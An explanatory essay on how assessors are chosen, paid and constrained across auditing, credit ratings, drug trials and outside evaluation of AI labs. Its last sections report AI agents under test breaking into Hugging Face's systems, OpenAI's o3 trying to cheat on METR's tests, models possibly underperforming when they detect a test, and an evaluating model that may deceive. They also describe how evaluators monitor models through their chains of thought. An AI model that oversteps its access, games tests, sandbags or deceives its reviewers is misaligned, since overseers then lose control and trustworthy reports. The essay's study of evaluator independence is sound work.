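Biased research does less harm if its readers allow for the bias. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested whether doctors do this. They invented three drugs and wrote summaries of trials with high, medium or low scientific rigour. Each summary either did not mention funding, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, or named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author. Each of 269 US internists (specialists in adult medicine) read three summaries, which together covered all three levels of rigour and all three funding conditions.

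The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also rated trials lower if a company had funded them. According to the extracts in Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones*, the odds that a doctor would be more willing to prescribe the drug were 32% lower if a company had funded the trial than if the summary did not mention funding. If half of the doctors would prescribe a drug when the summary did not mention funding, about 40% would prescribe it when told that a company had paid for the trial. The gap between company-funded and NIH-funded trials was larger.

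Doctors discounted even large, well-designed company-funded trials, which worried the researchers. Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reports that the researchers argued a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods. Companies pay for many important trials, and patients lose out if doctors ignore sound results.

But a reader cannot see everything that matters about a trial's quality. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that companies may have withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If these problems are more common in company-funded research, it is rational to trust it less, although nobody knows exactly how much less. Even a careful reader of the published vilazodone trials would not have known about the missing ones.

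A general discount, however, treats a company that publishes everything the same as one that hides its failures, so it gives neither a reason to change. Investors in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model have the same difficulty with single ratings.

It is also unclear whether doctors discount company trials in everyday practice. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), which defends the doctors' caution, states that they knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. If they knew this, some may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give. The invitation quoted by Science-Based Medicine mentioned only prescribing decisions, but each doctor saw three summaries, each with a different funding statement, and could have guessed the purpose.

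Two other experiments did not find the same effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest in an abstract had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in a trial's conclusions. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. On a scale of 1 to 10, the psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.6 on average when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.8 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

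Each psychiatrist saw only one summary, so nothing drew attention to the funding. Doctors usually come across papers this way too, so this is perhaps the more realistic test. The disclosure was also milder than in the American study, because the second author, rather than the first, had ties to the company.

The psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, rating the statement 8 out of 10 on average, and they trusted the trial less when its result was positive. But those most suspicious of company funding in general were no more likely to mark down the company-funded version. Like Moore and colleagues' advisers, they knew about the bias but did not correct for it in the case they were judging.

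## What happened when the rules were changed

Doctors and investors who know about a bias often fail to allow for it, so regulators have tried changing the rules. Most of these reforms followed a scandal, which makes their effects hard to measure. Auditors who have just watched a rival firm collapse will be more careful for a while under any rules, so anyone who compares the years before and after a new law will mistake that caution for an effect of the law.

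| Reform | What it changed | Who chooses the assessor now |
|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K reports, US | Companies announce auditor changes and recent disagreements | The company |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US, 2002 | Independent directors hire the auditor; a new body inspects audit firms | The company's audit committee |
| Compulsory rotation, EU, 2016 | Companies must change audit firms after a fixed period | The company, but it can't keep the same firm |
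| Random inspections, China, 2016 | The regulator draws audit firms by lot and examines them | The company |
| Shared deal data, US, 2010 | Agencies that weren't hired can see the data and publish ratings | The issuer, though others may volunteer |
| Rating assignment, US (never adopted) | A public board would pick the first agency | The issuer |
| Rating agency rules, EU, 2009–2013 | Public supervision and at least two ratings for structured securities | The issuer |
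| Trial registration, 2005 and 2007 | Researchers publish their plans and, for many trials, their results | The authors choose the journal |

### Reporting why an auditor left

A US public company that changes its auditor must announce the change on Form 8-K within four business days, according to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. It must state whether it had recently disagreed with its former auditor. Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) explains that the company must show this account to the former auditor and ask for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with it. A company that hides a dispute therefore risks having its former auditor contradict it publicly.

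Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens studied some 1,400 auditor dismissals and found that the disagreements and other concerns companies disclosed did not help predict which companies would later have to correct their accounts (Roddel, 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*).

The date of the dismissal was more useful. Companies that dismissed their auditors after the second quarter of the financial year were roughly 40% more likely to later correct their accounts. If 10% of companies that dismissed their auditors earlier in the year made corrections, about 14% of the late group would. Companies usually appoint an auditor early in the year, so a late dismissal means they changed their minds within months. Yet the late group was no more likely to report a dispute.

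Some of these corrections may have happened because the new auditor found an error that its predecessor missed. The research also covers only dismissals that took place, so it can't show whether the rule discourages others. But Lennox found opinion shopping in the US as well as in the UK, which had no such rule at the time, so any deterrent effect was too weak to stop the practice.

Burks and Stevens suggest that regulators ask companies directly about auditor dismissals. When the SEC did so in 2010, a company called Blue Wave Group gave far more detail than companies usually volunteer, replying that its auditor had given it a main contact who was still in school.

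### Moving the choice to independent directors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapses of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. It gave audit committees the power to hire and dismiss auditors, barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients, and created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms. As in the Gujarat experiment, these changes were introduced together, so their effects are hard to separate. There was also no comparison group of similar companies still under the old rules.

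Chung and colleagues compared opinion shopping by financially distressed companies before and after the PCAOB began work. According to the American Accounting Association, shopping fell sharply in 2004–2006 and then returned to its earlier level. Audit committees kept their new powers throughout, so those powers alone can't explain why the fall was temporary. Auditors' fear of the new inspectors, or of ending up like Arthur Andersen, is a more likely explanation, because that fear could have faded.

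The Act may have had a more lasting effect on stronger companies. Newton and colleagues, whose sample was mostly large and profitable companies, found no shopping for going-concern opinions after it. *The role of audit committees in managing relationships with external auditors*, which used 2,393 observations, found fewer auditor dismissals after unfavourable opinions and fewer by companies with stronger committees. However, a well-run company may both appoint a strong committee and have little reason to dismiss its auditor, so the committee may not explain the whole difference.

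Managers also seem to have kept much of their influence. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes interviews with 21 partners at Big Four firms, who averaged nearly 27 years of experience. The partners thought audit committees had become more diligent and independent. But they said that in practice the chief executive or finance director often still had the most influence over hiring and firing the auditor, and that auditors and managers usually settled contentious accounting questions before the committee heard of them. Interviews with 21 partners can't show how common this is, but the partners have little obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on managers.

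### Compulsory rotation

Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead audit partner to change every five years, but a company can keep the same firm indefinitely. Since 2016, the EU has normally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, although member states may allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it uses two auditors jointly.

In Magee and Tseng's model, an auditor gives in to a profitable client because it wants to keep it. An auditor with one year left has little to lose by being strict, so rotation should help most near the end of its term. But an auditor in its first year still has up to nine more years of fees to protect, and it knows the client least well. Rotation also gives the company a regular chance to look for a lenient firm without arousing suspicion.

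Italy has required auditor rotation since the 1970s, so its record is longer than that of the EU rule. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors spent about 17% more hours on the first audit but charged about 16% less. The auditors raised their fees later, and the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a rotation. Rotation therefore encouraged the low opening bids that make an auditor more dependent on keeping its client.

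Italian companies and their auditors had decades to adapt to the rotation rule, so these results may not hold everywhere. The EU also limited consulting fees in the same reform, which makes it hard to tell what rotation achieved on its own. Before the experiment in Gujarat began, factories there already had to change auditors every three years, and their audits were still unreliable.

### Inspecting the audit firms

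China's securities regulator left companies free to choose their auditors but began random inspections of audit firms in 2016. Each year it randomly selected two of the 40 firms licensed to audit listed companies, along with the inspectors. The inspectors focused on how a firm managed its branches and controlled quality, rather than on individual audits. In extreme cases a firm could lose its licence for securities work.

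Lennox's test, applied to 4,634 company-years from 2013 to 2018, shows that an audit firm's clients did less opinion shopping after the firm was inspected. The inspected firms also gave more unfavourable opinions, and their clients had to correct their accounts less often. The effect was clearest in branch offices, understaffed offices and firms outside the ten largest. Announcing the inspection policy made no measurable difference. With a 5% chance of inspection each year, a firm could reasonably put off expensive changes.

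The lottery makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, because the regulator did not pick firms that were already improving. But the regulator had drawn only six firms by 2018, so unrelated changes at one or two of them could still have affected the results, even with thousands of observations of their clients.

The PCAOB now wants to examine audit firms in a similar way. In June 2026 its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, announced that inspections would focus on firms' quality control systems and use individual audits to check how those systems work (CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*). The Chinese results give this approach some support. However, the PCAOB is proposing to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

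### The PCAOB in 2026

The audit firms don't choose the PCAOB, but it depends on the SEC, which appoints its board and approves its standards and budget (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*). George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, writes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. He adds that the SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and required it to cut staff.

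The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by more than 9%, to $362.1 million, and its chair's pay by 52% (Reuters, 2026, *Wall Street accounting watchdog sees 9% funding cut 2026, SEC says*). The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It is still pursuing enforcement, though, and has created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

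Its latest inspections of the Big Four found far fewer serious deficiencies, meaning cases where the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The share of inspected audits with such deficiencies was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Audit firms can challenge a draft report privately. The board completed all four reports on the same day in 2025 but over nine weeks in 2026, which could mean that firms had contested them. Kramer admits this is speculation. A PCAOB staff report in October found continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), but a report from the PCAOB can't settle whether the PCAOB has become more lenient.

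Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the fall between 2024 and 2025 at 1 in 14,000. That calculation treats the audits as random samples, and Logothetis has said they are not. If inspectors picked easier audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen even if the firms' work did not improve and the board did not interfere. An outsider can't tell which of these explanations is right.

### Opening up credit ratings

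After the financial crisis, the SEC tried to weaken issuers' control over ratings without changing who pays for them. Since 2010, issuers of structured securities have had to post the information they give their hired agencies on a website open to other registered agencies. An agency that lost a deal because it was too strict can use that information to publish its own rating and warn investors.

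Agencies have published few such ratings. The work on a complex deal can take weeks, nobody pays for it, and a harsh verdict may offend a bank that could hire the agency next time. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies* (2014) reports that Morningstar's rating agency considered shopping "alive and well" and believed issuers still tightly controlled selection. Morningstar competed with larger agencies for this business, so it had an interest in complaining. But it also said agencies had not yet lowered their standards, which makes its complaint more believable.

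A bolder proposal would have taken the first choice of rating agency away from the issuer. In May 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have created a board, made up mostly of investors, to assign an agency to each new structured security. The issuer could have bought further ratings but could not have avoided the assigned one. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead ordered the SEC to study the plan. SEC staff reported in 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in 2013, but the SEC never created the board.

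Opponents, including large rating agencies, argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve its methods, and that investors might mistake an assignment for a government endorsement. The board could have answered the first objection by giving more work to accurate agencies. But AAA bonds seldom default outside a crisis, so the board might have needed many years to learn which agencies were accurate.

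### European rating rules

The EU began to regulate rating agencies in 2009, gave a European authority the power to supervise them in 2011, and from 2013 required issuers of structured securities to obtain at least two ratings. Agencies must also disclose the securities that issuers have submitted to them for preliminary review, even if the issuer then hires another agency. This disclosure rule is close to the remedy that Sangiorgi and Spatt's model suggests.

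*The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effects in 12,469 European structured securities. It compared the spreads on securities sold before 2008 with those on securities sold after 2013. The spread is the extra interest a security pays above a benchmark rate. If investors suspect that an issuer is hiding bad ratings, they should demand a higher spread on a security with only one rating.

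Before 2008, securities with more than one rating had spreads about 19% lower than similar securities with a single rating. After 2013 the difference was about 3%, which could easily be due to chance. But securities with three ratings still had spreads about 26% lower than those with two, compared with 22% before the crisis. Investors may still suspect that an issuer with two ratings is hiding a third.

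Requiring two ratings reduces the reward for shopping without removing it. The best of three honest, independent ratings is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the average of the best two is still too high by 0.42.

The evidence on catering is weaker. Before 2008, investors demanded higher spreads on securities that agencies rated identically, perhaps because they suspected the agencies of agreeing to please the issuer. This premium disappeared after 2013. But when Karimov and colleagues matched similar securities, they found no significant premium in either period, so there may have been little for the reform to remove.

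Spreads reflect investors' fears rather than the agencies' conduct. The comparison also leaves out 2008 to 2013, when investors lost large sums and had good reason to stop trusting ratings. Karimov and colleagues cite a US study which found that, under different rules, catering also declined after the crisis while shopping continued. This suggests that the crisis itself may explain part of the European result.

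Enforcement was uneven too. About 20% of the securities sold after 2013 had a single rating in the data, up from 13% before 2008. The data cover only S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so some issuers may have met the requirement with a smaller agency.

### Registering trials before the results are known

Medical journals could act together, which made it harder for researchers to avoid one journal's rules by submitting to another. In 2005 a group of leading journals began refusing to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them publicly before recruiting the first patient. A 2007 US law required sponsors to register many drug and device trials and to post the results, usually within a year of the trial's main completion date.

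A register entry records a trial's planned main outcome before anyone knows which outcome will look best. Readers can later compare the entry with the published paper, as lawyers and researchers compared the internal documents on Study 329 with its paper.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

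Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that benefit as the main result. But ordinary heart treatment also improved over these decades, which left less for a new drug to add, and researchers may already have tested the most promising ideas. The register opened in 2000, so the study is better evidence about registration in general than about the rules of 2005 and 2007. It also covers publicly funded trials, and those with a company as co-sponsor were no more likely to report a benefit.

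Turner and colleagues' finding that journals reported failed antidepressant trials more accurately after registration became common is closer to the problem of commercial bias.

Many researchers did not follow the registration rules properly. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 published trials. Researchers had registered a clear main outcome before the trial ended in only 147 of them. Registering late gives little protection, because the researchers may already know the results. In 46 of the 147 trials, the paper's main outcome differed from the registered one.

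Sponsors also often fail to report results. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had posted results for 64% of 4,209 trials covered by the US law, and had posted them on time for 41%. Companies complied more often than universities. The government could fine offenders thousands of dollars a day but had not yet fined anyone.

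Journals have not always used the registers either. In the *COMPare* project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered or published plans. They found 58 with outcomes that were missing or added without explanation, and wrote to the journals about each. The journals published 23 of the letters.

### Disclosure and the power to choose

Most of these reforms made companies or assessors disclose more but still let clients choose their assessors. How well disclosure works depends on what must be disclosed. Trial registration and Form 8-K are both weakly enforced, but only registration gives outsiders a firm record to check. A trial register holds a dated plan that anyone can compare with the published paper, while Form 8-K relies on the company to describe its own dispute with its auditor after the event.

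Sarbanes-Oxley gave the choice of auditor to directors of the same company, and managers often kept their influence. Rotation forces a company to choose a new auditor, but the company still makes the choice. The Franken-Wicker board would have taken away the issuer's choice of agency for the first rating, but Congress dropped the proposal before anyone could test it. The best evidence for assigning assessors therefore still comes from Gujarat, where assignment was only one part of the reform.

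## How AI labs choose, admit and pay outside evaluators

No regulator assigns evaluators to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A lab decides which outsiders may test a model before release, how long they have and often what they may publish. Most outside testing of AI models up to December 2026 was also voluntary for the lab, whereas a listed company has to file an audit opinion every year.

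Some evaluators give a model tasks to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, or whether it deceives its users. Others review a lab's argument that its models are safe. Both need the lab's cooperation, because the lab holds the unreleased models and the internal records.

### Who tests which lab

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The evaluators it listed include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. It also listed two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

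| Company | Outside testers | Longest continuous access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Not given | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Nine named bodies, including METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI and CAISI | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Company approval for tests before release; none for independent tests of the released model |
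| Google DeepMind | Unnamed | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Company staff wrote the reports internally |
| xAI | Unnamed | More than 5 weeks | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | An academy under a Chinese ministry | Not given | Evaluators may publish without approval after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | Not given | Not given |

A company with no testers in the table may have used some without announcing it. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their testers, so outsiders cannot check whether the testers were competent or had ties to the companies. Google DeepMind let its testers choose their methods, but its own staff rated how harmful the models' answers were. One of OpenAI's nine testers was a team from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as the blogger miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for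 Frontier AI Models*.

A list of testers also doesn't show how a lab picked them. Banks could drop a strict rating agency before it had published anything, and a lab could do the same to an evaluator whose methods tend to produce alarming results. But evaluators are less interchangeable than rating agencies. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Apollo Research in deception, so a lab that dropped one of them might leave a visible gap in its testing rather than get a more favourable result from a rival.

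Government institutes don't need a lab's money, but they have generally needed its consent to test its models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that let the US government test their models. In August the leading US companies accepted a wider voluntary framework for government reviews. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so the public will not know which models it covers. If no review of a new model appears, outsiders can't tell whether the company refused one or the model fell outside the framework.

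### Fees, credits and donors

METR's policy is to take no payment from labs for its assessments. Google DeepMind pays its testers. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result, but an evaluator, like an auditor, may still hope for another contract.

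The largest paid arrangement so far is between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in September that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the lab, with access comparable to an employee's (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better (*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

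A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could easily survive the loss of one client, but its evaluation team might find it harder if few other labs hire it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, which gives it an interest in the industry beyond any evaluation fee. US accounting firms were in a similar position in the 1980s, when they sold consulting to the companies they audited.

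An evaluator that refuses the labs' money needs other funding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that its employment check misses pending job offers. Even if a lab doesn't pay an evaluator, the evaluator may hope to work there or rely on a donor who has invested in it. These ties are possible conflicts of interest, but they don't show that any particular evaluation was wrong.

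A lab can also fund a test instead of paying an evaluator to run one. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Epoch's contract did not allow it to reveal the funding earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

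Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch held back some problems that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch also admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. There is no public evidence that OpenAI cheated, but readers of the o3 result could not judge how much to trust it without knowing who had paid for the test and who had seen the answers. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power. Still, OpenAI's funding did not stop Epoch from publishing a much lower score.

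### Days, weeks and missing tests

Time is the easiest part of access to measure. The figures below come from the blogger miclchen's list, which an AI model compiled from public documents and miclchen spot-checked.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
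| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days (about four weeks) of testing as appropriate for most serious risks. None of these tests lasted that long, although METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The list is not evidence of a steady trend, because the evaluators and their work differed and many labs have not published how long their testers had.

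Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided it would need much longer to develop suitable experiments and gave no formal assessment. An auditor who lacks the information to form an opinion can similarly issue a disclaimer. Anthropic disclosed Apollo's decision in its system card, the document in which a lab describes a new model and its tests, so readers at least knew that Apollo had not given an assessment.

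Labs compete to release models quickly, and their own staff also work to tight deadlines, so a short testing period doesn't show that a lab fears the result. But whatever the lab's motive, an evaluator with three working days is in much the same position as an auditor hired late in the year.

The type of access can matter more than the number of days. Safeguards may make a model refuse to help with a dangerous task, so an evaluator needs a version without them to measure what the model can do. Some models may also underperform deliberately when they detect a test. OpenAI let several evaluators of GPT-5 read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because this can reveal behaviour that the answers don't show. Google DeepMind's testers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, but only by sending it questions and reading the replies.

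Evaluators also need to keep their tests private, since a lab that records the questions could train its next model on them. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they did not log or keep what testers typed. Anthropic gave evaluators a similar setting, and OpenAI offered one on request where it was technically feasible.

### Who approves the findings

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with evaluators, which few companies in any of the fields above have done. An evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research, but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI's confidential information includes the contract's terms and whatever an evaluator produces by using an unreleased model.

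Suppose an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw in an early version of a model, and OpenAI then releases a later version. The evaluator would still need approval to publish the finding, because the contract also covers unreleased versions. It could test the released model and publish that result without approval, but the flaw might be gone, or the safeguards might hide it.

OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports under these terms. OpenAI has good reasons for some control, since a report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or explain how to misuse the model. But the extracts do not say that OpenAI can refuse approval only for such reasons, and readers who see only approved reports cannot tell whether it has refused any.

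METR obtained better terms in early 2026, when it assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and information about how they monitored the agents. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR needed each company's permission to release that company's non-public information, but the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy.

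METR disclosed the concessions it had made in return. A company could withdraw at any point before approving its information, and METR would not tell the public. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it objected to relatively few. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with them.

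The option to leave silently is the most worrying of these terms, because readers can't allow for a withdrawal they don't know about, just as investors can't allow for a hidden rating. A company could have left when it saw where its assessment was heading, and readers would have assumed it had never joined. All four participants that METR named stayed to the end, but readers can't tell from the report whether the option to leave affected what METR wrote about them. METR stands by its conclusions, and its admission that it softened some details gives readers more information than a bare statement of independence would.

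### The best of 27 versions

A lab can get a better published result without controlling what the assessor writes, by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site's operators let a few companies test many versions privately and withdraw the ones they didn't want to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

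If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would be too high by about two standard deviations of the measurement error. If that standard deviation were 8 points on the site's scale, luck would add about 16 points. Selecting the highest score is therefore a form of rating shopping, even with a single honest assessor.

The operators, then called LMArena, disputed some of the figures and replied that private testing was a published policy, that any developer could use it, and that it helped developers find the version people liked best. They had a point, because versions of a model do differ, so part of the winner's lead is deserved. New votes after release will also gradually correct a lucky score. But until then, readers can't adjust for the luck unless they know how many versions the company tried. The company may also release a different version from the one that was ranked. In April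 2025, the Llama 4 model near the top of the ranking was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released to the public.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to look into the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published the results in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which gives an unusually full account of the terms they worked under.

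OpenAI limited the outside evaluators to investigating events from 26 June to 13 July. Related events had begun in May and continued after 13 July, but were out of scope. Nearly all the data the evaluators reviewed dated from 7 July or later, which may be why *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Most of the questions were about which models were involved, what the agents did and why. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were adequate. Many outsiders would have wanted those answers most. A financial auditor who accepted a comparable limit on an ordinary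 audit could not give a clean opinion on the accounts as a whole.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although it had agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators marked one place where OpenAI had removed details of how a model was trained, and stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's other comments on the draft led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. Readers can't see the draft, so they have to trust the investigators' judgment about whether these changes mattered.

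The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to analyse far more data than three people could read. They estimate that this would have cost about $400,000. The free use made them reliant on OpenAI's help and its model, though it was not income, since they could hardly have spent it on anything else. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident. The investigators warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. They also could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it either.

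OpenAI improved some of the terms during the investigation. It had planned for two days on site, but when the investigators found gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, added about 1,200 records of agents' activity to the original 285 or so, and raised the limits on how much analysis they could run. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. A company that only wanted a quick endorsement would have had little reason to do this. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind.

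Critics objected that an investigation should not count as independent when the company sets its limits and can edit non-public information out of the result. They also argued that OpenAI could leave the same investigators out of the next investigation if it disliked this one. In their view, OpenAI could take credit for outside scrutiny while deciding how far it went. Most did not accuse the investigators of dishonesty, and some praised their work.

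Both views are reasonable because they compare the investigation with different things. The public learned much more from the investigation than it would have from OpenAI's own report alone, including the investigators' doubts about their own methods. But the investigators could only do what OpenAI agreed to, and OpenAI could have refused the extra days it granted. The investigation is therefore good evidence on the questions it covered, but it provides no evidence about how well OpenAI handled the incident.

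### What happened to access after criticism

Fear of losing access could influence an evaluator the way fear of losing fees influences an auditor. Bak-Coleman argues that the Evaluator Forum's standard cannot deal with this problem, even when evaluators are not paid. METR has admitted that its relationships with companies affected some of its choices, which is direct evidence that the concern is real.

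METR's 2026 reports describe no case in which a lab cut or narrowed METR's access after an unfavourable finding, and critics of these arrangements warn of such retaliation without giving an example. The nearest case involves an ordinary customer. Marcus and Southen (2024) wrote in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that the image-generation company Midjourney banned Southen, a film artist, after he reported that its software could reproduce scenes from films, and later banned a second account of his. Midjourney had not invited him to test anything, so the case is weak evidence of how the large labs treat the evaluators they choose.

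METR's record suggests the opposite. In April 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat on some of its tests. OpenAI later gave METR three weeks with GPT-5, access to internal models in early 2026, and the six days in its offices that summer.

In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence Anthropic had presented was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, in which it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the basis of Anthropic's report alone, but its own tests of the model and other later evidence persuaded it.

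METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make to its report. Readers could therefore see what METR had objected to before Anthropic responded, whereas investors seldom see the objections an auditor raised before the company responded.

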